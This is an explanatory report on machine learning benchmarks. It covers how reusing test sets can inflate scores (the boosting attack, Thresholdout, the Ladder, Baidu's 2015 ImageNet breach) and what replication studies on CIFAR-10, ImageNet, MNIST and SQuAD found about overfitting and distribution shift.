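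The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson made the broader argument in 2024. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging machine learning research by its ideas instead of its leaderboard gains, cites their description of benchmarking as an "epistemic monoculture". They mean that a field has come to rely on one way of producing knowledge, which favours certain tasks and sidelines other goals. On this view, deep learning dominates partly because of the tests, since a method that improves with more data and computing is well suited to a contest over a single score.

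An earlier study by Koch and colleagues, summarised by Eriksson and colleagues, found that most of the research communities it examined were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that researchers at a handful of elite institutions had introduced the dominant ones. In prominent computer vision papers, more than 70% of the benchmark datasets came from other domains. Eriksson and colleagues also report that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They link this to benchmarks that favour whoever has the most data and computing power, though rising costs alone could explain much of it.

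The evidence on datasets shows that testing has narrowed, but not that the tests led researchers to abandon other methods, since researchers would also abandon those methods if they were worse.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, thinks benchmarks did the opposite. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, he credits ImageNet and similar tests with the change of opinion about neural networks. He suspects that without them the change might have taken many more years or never happened.

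Both accounts could be right about different periods. Neural networks were outsiders when they won on ImageNet, but their victory made them the default, and a new outsider now has to beat a method that thousands of people have spent years refining. A new method can still win if it is already better, but contests offer little to an idea that needs five years of work before it can compete.

Campolo argues that benchmarks won acceptance partly because they calm disputes among engineers. Researchers agree on a test, compete to improve the score, and set their theoretical disagreements aside. He worries that they may then not ask whether they chose the right test, which their results on it cannot show. But he also notes that benchmarks are meant to reduce everything to one number, and practitioners don't seem especially troubled by this.

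### Do scores predict real use?

People outside research mainly need to know whether the higher-scoring model will be better at their work. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain request. Others used exam questions, partly realistic tasks or artificial puzzles, and relied on readers to accept that results on these predict performance on real work.

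Medicine has some of the clearest evidence that a benchmark score can be only weakly connected to the ability it names. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which models' scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with their performance in clinical work. Eriksson and colleagues describe a comparison of existing clinical benchmarks with what medical practitioners said they wanted to use AI for. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and the tasks practitioners requested most urgently had no benchmark.

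Gutierrez and colleagues tried to repair existing benchmarks. They started with more than 4,000 language models' answers to about 21,000 questions from five standard benchmarks, and a separate ranking of the models by how helpful or honest their responses were. Their method learned a weight for each question, giving more weight to questions on which the higher-ranked models did better. They then used the weighted questions to rank models that had not been used to set the weights.

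They measured success by how often the benchmark ranked the preferred model in a pair first, which guessing would do half the time. For the largest models, the ordinary unweighted score was right between 48% and 57% of the time, depending on the quality and how the researchers had measured it. Reweighting raised this to between 62% and 78%. The single task that best matched the preferences was right between 62% and 69% of the time, so a well-chosen part of a benchmark collection can be a better guide than its average.

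This partly supports benchmarks, because the old questions did contain information about which models people might prefer, and equal weighting had hidden it. The straightforward fix, though, needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Gutierrez and colleagues found that as few as 20 models could be enough, but only if someone already knew which 20 to choose.

The researchers simulated user preferences with reward models instead of asking actual users. The reward models scored each language model's answers to a sixth benchmark, a test of following instructions. A hospital or a law firm might prefer different models. The method also inherits any faults in the reward models. If they favour long answers, the repaired benchmark, whose new weights are fitted to their ratings, will favour models that write long answers.

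## In theory, how fast reuse wears out a test set

Advocates and critics of shared tests disagree about whether scores stay trustworthy when thousands of teams reuse one test set. We can use sampling theory to calculate how much damage reuse could do at worst, but not to decide who is right about a particular benchmark. The worst case depends heavily on whether competitors use earlier scores when they build later models.

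### When nobody reacts to the scores

Suppose that *k* models exist before anyone collects the test set, and a referee then scores each on the same *n* examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given model's test accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²*n*).

The chance that at least one of the *k* scores is off by more than ε can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 2*k*e^(−2ε²*n*). Setting this equal to δ, the risk that the referee will accept, and solving for ε gives the worst error to expect:

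ε = √( ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*) )

With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and a 5% risk, 2*k*/δ is 40,000, and its natural logarithm is 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023. So the referee can be 95% confident that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 percentage points of their true values.

The number of models has little effect on the margin of error, because it appears only inside the logarithm. The margin is 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 points for a million. Choosing the winner after seeing every score is also safe, since the guarantee covers all the models at once. If competitors fixed their models before seeing any test scores, a test set of ordinary size could be reused almost indefinitely.

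### When they do

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model is fixed before the test examples are drawn at random. If a competitor builds a model using earlier scores, the model depends on those examples, so the inequality doesn't apply to it. The step from one model to *k* models, which adds up the limits for each model, is still valid, but models built from earlier scores have no valid limit to add.

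In an extreme case, a competitor answers "yes" to all 10,000 questions on a yes/no test, then changes one answer at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls. After about 10,000 submissions, the competitor knows every answer and can score 100% without a model.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe the boosting attack, a trick that takes much less effort. In a slightly stronger version, a competitor submits 400 sets of random guesses on the same 10,000 questions. Each set has a true accuracy of 50%, but the scores vary around that figure by chance, with a standard error of half a percentage point. The competitor then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so a set that scored 49.7% becomes one that scores 50.3%. The 400 sets now average about 50.4%.

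The competitor's last submission is a majority vote. On a typical test question, about 201.6 of the 400 votes are right, instead of the 200 expected by chance. The number of right votes varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10, so the average is 0.16 standard deviations above half, and the majority is right on about 56.3% of the questions. On new questions the majority would be right half the time, because the votes are still coin flips.

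The missing 6.3 points are an adaptivity gap, the part of a score that comes from adaptive overfitting and would vanish on fresh data from the same source. If all 401 submissions had been fixed before any was scored, the formula above would have allowed an error of only 2.2 points. Blum and Hardt's version discards the guessers that score below half instead of reversing them, which would bring the vote to about 54.5%. In both versions the excess grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*). Four times as many guessers would roughly double the excess, and a test with a million questions would cut it to 0.6 points.

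A team that tries 400 small changes to its system, keeps the ones that raised its test score and combines them is doing something similar to entering coin flips in a contest. Even if the changes were useless, the combined system would appear to be an improvement.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how easily an honest analyst can overfit a holdout set by reusing it. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip. Their simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data and, as a seemingly prudent check, kept only those that showed the same correlation in the holdout. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier and tested it on the holdout. It scored over 63%, although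 no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The score was inflated because the same holdout had been used to choose the variables.

### Counting what the competitor learns

The safe formula works for the boosting attack if it counts every final vote the competitor could have submitted. The competitor learned whether each of the 400 guessers scored above half, and those 400 yes-or-no facts determined the final vote. There were therefore up to 2^400 possible votes, and the formula can cover them because they were all fixed before the competitor saw a score. With all of them counted, it allows an error of 11.9 points, which is more than the 6.3 that the attack achieved.

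Dwork and colleagues turn this into a general rule. If everything an analyst has learned from the holdout fits in *b* bits, the analyst has at most 2^*b* possible next steps, and the usual guarantee holds if it allows for all of them. How fast a test set wears out therefore depends on how much information its scores reveal. The number of submissions matters mainly because a plain leaderboard reveals a little with each one.

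Contest organisers try to limit this with crude rules. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, restricted how often teams could submit and, to some extent, how many digits of a score they saw. At the time it rounded scores to five decimal places, which Blum and Hardt showed is far too fine to stop the attack on any test set of realistic size.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed that the referee should disclose the holdout score only when there is something to correct. In their algorithm, Thresholdout, the referee has both the training set and the holdout and answers each request in this way:

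- The referee computes the model's score on both sets.
- If the two scores agree to within a threshold, such as 4 points, the referee reports the training score. The analyst could have computed this alone, so the only news is that the model has not overfitted.
- If the scores differ by more than that, the referee reports the holdout score with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
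- When the budget is spent, the referee stops answering.

The referee also adds noise to the threshold. The size of the noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member of it. With this noise, replacing any single holdout example would barely change how likely the answers are, so the analyst can't learn much about the chance features of that example.

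Dwork and colleagues prove that every answer is probably accurate until the budget runs out, if the holdout is large enough. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of requests, as in the safe case, and with roughly the square root of the budget. An analyst can therefore check an enormous number of models as long as few of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, identifies the reusable holdout's weakness as its limit of about *n*² bad hypotheses.

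In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When the researchers made 20 of the 10,000 variables weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout did not hide real patterns.

The proof is much less practical than the experiment. Suppose the referee wants 1,000 answers within 5 points of the truth, at 95% confidence, and allows for a single correction. By the paper's formula, the holdout needs about seven million examples, whereas about 2,100 would be enough for 1,000 models fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the values in the proof for direct use, and their experiment used much less noise than the proof requires.

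Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm fast enough to be practical can use a test set of *n* examples to accurately answer more than about *n*² questions from an adversary who knows the distribution the data was drawn from. Anyone running a leaderboard beyond that limit has to offer a weaker guarantee.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt do promise less. They noticed that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new submission with the competitor's previous record. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the competitor sees it, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and it becomes the record. Otherwise the competitor sees the old record again and learns only that the attempt fell short.

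This works because a competitor can set only a few records. With a margin of 5 points, the record can rise only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions the competitor makes. A short list of which submissions set records, and with what scores, therefore contains everything the competitor has learned. Blum and Hardt then apply the safe formula to every submission that any such list could have led to.

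With the Ladder, the error of the published record grows at most as the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, compared with the square root of *k*/*n* for a plain leaderboard under attack. No leaderboard can do better than the square root of log(*k*)/*n*, even if competitors fix all their models in advance, so a better guarantee than the Ladder's might be possible.

The guarantee is loose for test sets of realistic size. With 10,000 questions and a margin of 5 points, Blum and Hardt's theorem ensures only that the record is within about 16 points of the truth after 1,000 submissions, which is useless in a close contest. But the bound grows slowly. After a million submissions it is still only about 19 points, and by then a competitor on a plain leaderboard could have worked out every answer.

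Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. It accepts a new record if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference, using a paired comparison like the one between models A and B earlier in this report. They attacked it with random guessers on 4,000 hidden labels. The plain leaderboard soon showed a false improvement that grew with the number of submissions. Under the Ladder, the error was no larger than the best score expected from that many random guessers. Each new record made the next one harder to reach by luck, so the attacker learned something from very few guessers.

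The Ladder also barely changed the rankings when Blum and Hardt used it to replay 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. That contest had shown little overfitting, and the top ten entries were very close together. On the data that Kaggle had kept back for the final ranking, only two of them, in eighth and ninth place, differed significantly from the leader.

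Blum and Hardt used this to suggest why ordinary leaderboards sometimes last so well. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best "effectively simulate our algorithm", even if the referee doesn't run it. Because they ignore small differences, chance features of the test set don't influence their next design.

The explanation depends entirely on how researchers behave. It fits a researcher who checks a leaderboard twice a year to see if a new method has clearly won, but not one who scores twenty variants on the test set and keeps whatever gained a tenth of a point. Blum and Hardt present it as an intuitive explanation and did not measure how researchers use test sets.

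### Baidu's thirty accounts

Limits on submissions also rely on competitors not opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates the effect on the Ladder when each account has its own record. The number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a competitor opens 30 accounts, the test set might need to be 30 times as large. Blum and Hardt had suggested keeping one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which doesn't rely on competitors being honest about who they are.

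In the best-known breach of a shared test, a team from the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to evade ImageNet's limit of two test evaluations a week. The team submitted at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions over the whole period. ImageNet (2015) announced the breach in May 2015 and identified the team two weeks later.

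Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) reports that Baidu's team had claimed a record low error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google and Microsoft. The organisers said this result was not directly comparable with anyone else's, because a team with many attempts can submit a set of nearly identical systems and report whichever scores best, and can also use the test scores to decide what to develop next. The boosting attack uses test scores in this second way.

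Picking the best of many similar entries would not have gained the team much. ImageNet's test set had 100,000 images, so if 200 equally good entries had error rates around 4.6%, the luckiest would appear about 0.2 percentage points better than it was, or less if the entries failed on the same images. The organisers called the advantage "small but potentially significant". Nobody can calculate the gain from using the scores to guide development without knowing what the team changed after each one, and the organisers declined to work with any team to interpret its results.

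They asked the team not to submit anything for 12 months, because its later systems might build on what it had learned. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu later dismissed an unnamed member of the team after finding that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit.

The organisers caught this breach because the limit was explicit and the server kept records. Researchers who use a public test set have the answers on their own computers, so their use of it leaves no such record.

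### Many ways to be best

The Ladder's guarantee assumes a single ranking. Language model benchmarks often report separate scores for mathematics, coding, translation and other tasks, so a submission that sets no overall record can still be the best choice for some users.

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) work out how large a benchmark's hidden test set must be to keep all its reported scores accurate. Their benchmark has *d* criteria, such as tasks, which users may weight however they like. A developer submits *k* models, one after another, and may use all earlier feedback. After each submission, the referee reports the best weighted score so far under whatever weights a user asks for.

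If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set size needed grows only as log *k*, as it does with one ranking. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and reaches the order of √*k* once there are about log *k* of them. The best known methods for accurately scoring every adaptively chosen submission also need a test set of that order, so the Ladder no longer allows a smaller one. For a million submissions, log *k* is about 14 and √*k* is 1,000. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these figures show how the required size grows, not the actual number of test questions.

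A small example shows why using several criteria wears out a test set faster. Three models are submitted in turn and score (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria, where lower is better. With equal weights, the second model beats the first, 0.4 to 0.5. If only the second criterion counts, the third model beats both others with a score of 0.1. Each new model sets a record for some choice of weights, so the referee has to report something new every time.

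With one criterion, if each record must beat the last by 5 points, there can be only about 20 records. Allouah and Duchi prove that with *d* criteria, the number of possible records can grow exponentially with *d*, even with a fixed margin. With enough criteria, nearly all *k* submissions can be records under some weighting. The developer can then work out each submission's chance error from the reports, as on a plain leaderboard. Hiding the scores and naming only the approximate winner doesn't help much, because the developer can enter a model beside others of known quality and narrow down its score from which one wins.

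Allouah and Duchi also give an algorithm, the Frontier Ladder, that keeps a submission's results only if it clearly beats earlier ones under some allowed weighting. It adds noise to what it releases and comes close to the best possible guarantee. Limiting the weights helps more. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, the requirement doesn't reach the order of √*k* until there are about as many criteria as submissions. But then a user who cares about a mixture of tasks can't use the benchmark to choose a model.

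To see whether this matters on real benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi attacked four collections of language model tests using archived answers. They picked two existing models with different strengths and created thousands of routers, rules that each assign every question to one of the two models at random. They submitted the routers, received limited feedback, and built a final router that followed the majority vote of those that had done well.

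They compared two kinds of feedback. Under record feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it beat every earlier one. Under profile feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless some earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Both are stricter than the usual practice of publishing every score.

Allouah and Duchi then measured the gap between the best published score on the reused questions and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives the 90th percentile of the largest gap, in percentage points, over 250 random splits of the questions. A false winner is a final router that came first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

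| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Gap, profile feedback | Gap, record feedback | False winners, profile feedback | False winners, record feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100.0% | 61.2% |
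| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, under profile feedback, the final router's average rank was 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out ones. On that benchmark, the attacker saw results for about 1,000 random routers under profile feedback and about two under record feedback.

Record feedback also produced false winners, in nearly half of the trials on average. Unlike the Ladder, it required no minimum margin, so even the smallest lucky improvement counted as a record. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% under record feedback but only to 66.8% under profile feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but also began to hide real improvements.

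The attacker had advantages that an ordinary developer lacks. It made 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, far more than a human team would make by hand, though an automated researcher might. The reused sets were also small, with between 204 and 2,721 questions. The attack was designed to fit noise, whereas a developer trying to build a better model will find some real improvements.

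Allouah and Duchi say they have shown a vulnerability but not how often ordinary development runs into it. They question the reassurance that people draw from the Ladder. Researchers who respond only to clear records may be safe on a benchmark with one ranking, as ImageNet had, but that experience may not carry over to a benchmark with many. To find out, Allouah and Duchi say, someone would have to trace which comparisons guided the development of later models and check whether the gains persist on fresh samples from the same source.

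## What fresh test sets showed about ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and other benchmarks

To check how much reuse of a test set has inflated scores, researchers can test the same models on new examples from the same source. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues did this for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had competed on for almost ten years.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues began with CIFAR-10, a 2009 collection of 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Its test set holds 10,000 of them. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) scored 30 models on about 2,000 new images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) added newer models and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet.

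### Rebuilding two test sets

CIFAR-10's pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that its makers gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its noun so they could copy the mix of nouns in their new test set. The mix is odd in places, with "stealth bomber" the most common noun in the airplane class.

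One member of the team then took the role of the students who had labelled the original images, followed their instruction sheet, and picked about 9,000 candidates. Another took the role of the supervising researchers and removed the doubtful ones. The team sampled from the rest so that each noun had the same share as in the original dataset, and removed near-copies of old images. They ran no models on the new images until the set was complete.

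"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" modelled its new ImageNet test set on the original validation set of 50,000 images, because most researchers had developed and tested their models on that set. The new photographs came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original team had used, and had a similar range of upload dates. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then repeated the original labelling job. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and the name of a class, and selected the images that belonged to it.

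At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. A low frequency suggests that the image is confusing or mislabelled. The grids also included some old ImageNet images, so the team could measure old and new images in the same way. For each of the 1,000 classes, they chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the models they tested:

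| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
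| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

The best ImageNet model's score on the easier five-guess measure fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. But the ranking barely changed, and a straight line predicts the new scores well from the old ones:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points
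- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. In the 2018 study, the best model's lead over a standard ResNet was 4 points on the old CIFAR-10 images and 8 on the new ones.

### What caused the drop

Let S be the old test set and D the source it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its source. If A is a model's accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

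A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The difference A(S) − A(D) is the adaptivity gap. The difference A(D) − A(D′) is the distribution gap, which comes from any shift between the old source and the new one. The last difference is the sampling error of the new test set, which nobody had used before.

Recht and colleagues could measure only the total drop in accuracy. They could rule out sampling error, because it is at most about one point for 10,000 images and not much more for 2,000. To choose between adaptive overfitting and the distribution gap, they compared models from different years. Later models come after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if adaptive overfitting were the main cause, they would lose more accuracy on new images. They lost less, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the likely cause.

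They acknowledge that the argument cannot rule out adaptive overfitting that helped all models equally. If early and late models had all gained three points from it, for example, every model would lose those points on new data, and the slope would not change. Detecting this would require new data from exactly the same source, which they did not have.

A slope above 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a harder test can produce it without any change in how much the models overfit. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this. Each image has a difficulty τ, which follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill *s* gets an image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Its accuracy on the whole test is then

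accuracy = Φ( (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

If the new test has a higher average difficulty but the same spread, every classifier moves down by the same amount on the bell-curve scale, and the ranking stays the same. The drop in percentage points is smaller for the best classifiers because their accuracy is already near 100%.

A constant shift on the probit scale fits the CIFAR-10 results well. ResNet-110's fall from 93.5% to 85.2% is a shift of 0.47. The same shift predicts new scores of 95.3% for the top model, 89.8% for Wide ResNet and 72.4% for random features, and the actual scores were 95.5%, 89.7% and 73.1%. If adaptivity gaps had grown, the later models would have lost extra accuracy, and they did not. But the slope of 1.69 between original and new accuracy does not show that they had become more robust.

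The fit is less close on ImageNet. AlexNet's shift predicts an accuracy of about 74% for the top model, which got 72.2%. Adaptive overfitting would produce a shortfall in this direction, but the shortfall is small and could also come from a different spread of difficulty in the new images. Recht and colleagues do not claim that their model of the shift is the true explanation.

They also checked whether overfitting to the old CIFAR-10 test set could have lowered every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount. They divided the training images into five parts and used each in turn as a substitute test set, training three models on the other four parts plus the old test images. If the models' designs had fitted the quirks of the old test images, the models should have done worse on the substitutes. The weakest of the three scored 93.6% on the old test set, between 93.5% and 94.0% on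 the five substitutes, and 84.9% on the new images. The other two showed the same pattern. The substitutes were not completely fresh, since researchers had been training models on those images for years, but the result makes a large adaptivity gap hard to believe.

Several other explanations for the CIFAR-10 drop also failed:

- About 800 of the 10,000 old test images had near-copies in the training set, a mild form of contamination. Removing them would lower a typical score by only 0.6 points.
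- Retuning a model's settings for the new images raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Networks trained to tell old images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
- Nine graduate students labelled the images that models found hardest in each set. On average, they did slightly better on the new ones.

The ImageNet experiments showed more directly that the choice of images matters. The team built two more test sets from the same Flickr photographs, using images that more workers had selected. All three new sets had correct labels, and on average more than 70% of workers had selected the images, compared with 71% for the original ImageNet images.

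| How the team chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks that researchers had built since AlexNet. Accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends heavily on how strictly the images were chosen. Comparisons between models on the same images are not affected in this way.

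### A mistake in the replication

The 73% and 71% in that experiment seemed to show that the matching had worked and that the new images were, if anything, slightly easier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new images were harder, because Recht's team had used the selection frequencies in a flawed way.

With only ten or so workers per image, a selection frequency is a noisy estimate. If seven out of ten workers select a photograph from the unfiltered Flickr pool, where many images are poor, its measured frequency is probably too high by chance. If they select one from ImageNet, whose makers had already removed the poor images, its measured frequency is more likely to be too low. Matching the two sets on measured frequency therefore tends to pair ImageNet images with worse Flickr images. The winner of a close leaderboard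 looks better than it is for the same reason.

Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to two piles of coins, one fair and one rigged to always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and look the same as the rigged ones. Flipping them again is the only way to tell them apart. Recht's team used the same measurements to choose the new images and to check that they matched the original ones, so the check could not expose the problem.

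Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the bias with a simplified model in which the new test set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. The pool's share is (α + β)/(*n* + α + β), where *n* is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of quality in the pool. In their example, with α = β = 2 and ten workers, the share is about 29%. Adding workers would reduce it but never eliminate it.

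To measure the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues showed old and new images to 40 fresh workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. They then estimated how accurate the models would be on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones:

- Before any correction, the average drop in accuracy was 11.7 points.
- Matching on the new measurements from 40 workers reduced it to 5.7 points.
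- A standard statistical correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6 points.
- A fuller statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points either way.

They also reduced the number of workers per image in the original team's data from ten to five. The accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause.

This correction weakens the claim that ImageNet models lose years of progress on almost identical data, since the new data was less similar than it seemed. After the correction, the slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer clearly lost less accuracy than earlier ones. They did not clearly lose more either, as they would if the adaptivity gap were growing.

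Engstrom and colleagues could not determine how much of the remaining 3.6 points came from adaptive overfitting and how much from distribution shift. Some of it may come from further bias in the replication. Workers differ in how readily they select images, and the old images had passed two rounds of judging several years apart, while the new ones had passed only one. Unless other differences made the new images easier, adaptive overfitting probably accounts for no more than a few points on ImageNet.

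Because Recht's team had published its code, Engstrom and colleagues were able to find the mistake about a year after the ImageNet replication appeared. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where Recht's team had matched images by noun instead of by selection frequency.

### Tests with no distribution gap

Recht and colleagues suggested that benchmark creators keep an extra test set hidden for several years. It would come from exactly the same source as the public one, so any drop in accuracy beyond sampling error would be due to adaptive overfitting. The drop would be detectable even if it were the same for every model.

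MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. In *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits* (2019), Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000 and tested classifiers on them. They found that after researchers had used the released digits for some 25 years, the reported error rates were slightly off, but the ranking of classifiers was still broadly reliable.

Kaggle contests, like the Netflix Prize, decide the final ranking on a hidden test set. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared leaderboard scores with final scores in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This evidence is broader than that from the image benchmarks because the contests covered many kinds of data and scoring methods.

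The results for language were similar. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, asks questions about passages from Wikipedia. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), John Miller and colleagues built four new test sets for it. On fresh Wikipedia passages, they found no evidence of adaptive overfitting after several years of heavy use. The other three sets used different kinds of text, and the models' average scores fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Changing the kind of text was a much larger problem than overfitting to the test questions.

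Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset about as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in most other ways. They then used it to retrain the main model designs that researchers had developed for ImageNet. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and their improvements over earlier designs were similar in relative size.

Unlike the other studies, ImageNot tests whether a better model design is still better after training on new data. Recht's team asked only whether a trained model keeps its score on new images. Salaudeen and Hardt's question is closer to what a researcher choosing a method wants to know. Their study is good evidence for Hardt's view that rankings are the most useful thing benchmarks produce, though it covers only image classification.

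### Why reuse did less harm than it could have

Years of competition on these benchmarks seem to have caused much less overfitting to the test sets than the boosting attack could. Blum and Hardt attribute this to researchers reacting only to clear new records, as the Ladder does. Two other groups proposed explanations that depend less on how researchers behave.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong. On average, they agreed on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, models of the same accuracy would have agreed on 62%.

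When models are similar, chance raises or lowers their scores on a test set by similar amounts, so choosing the best of them inflates the score only a little. A majority vote of similar models also has less independent chance variation to combine than in the boosting attack.

Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could safely score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images if they had fixed all the models in advance. They asked for 95% confidence that every score was within one point of the truth:

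- Without taking similarity into account, the limit is about 257,000 models.
- Allowing for the similarity they observed raises the limit about fourfold.
- If some images are easy for every model, and mistakes on the rest are independent, the limit is about 100 million.

They acknowledge that the last assumption is not quite true, because models also share mistakes on the harder images. They think this probably makes the real limit even higher.

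Guarantees are harder to prove for competitors who change their models in response to test scores. Mania and colleagues prove a better guarantee for them too, but only if all the models they might have built are similar enough, and nobody can list those models. As partial evidence of similarity, they looked at an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Twenty randomly chosen designs from that search agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% expected from their accuracy alone.

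Overfitting a test set through repeated submissions is also harder when the test has more classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, showed that someone deliberately overfitting a test with *m* classes needs at least about *m* times as many submissions to raise their score as much as on a yes/no test. Random guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes are almost always wrong, so their scores reveal little about the correct label of any particular image.

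A real competitor starts from a good model and can do better than random guessing. Feldman and colleagues designed an attack that tries to choose between a model's two most likely answers for each image, which turns much of the test back into yes/no questions. Their best attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions, while the same number of random guessers would gain about 10 points on a yes/no test with 50,000 questions. Feldman and colleagues think an honest researcher is unlikely to carry out such a sophisticated attack by accident.

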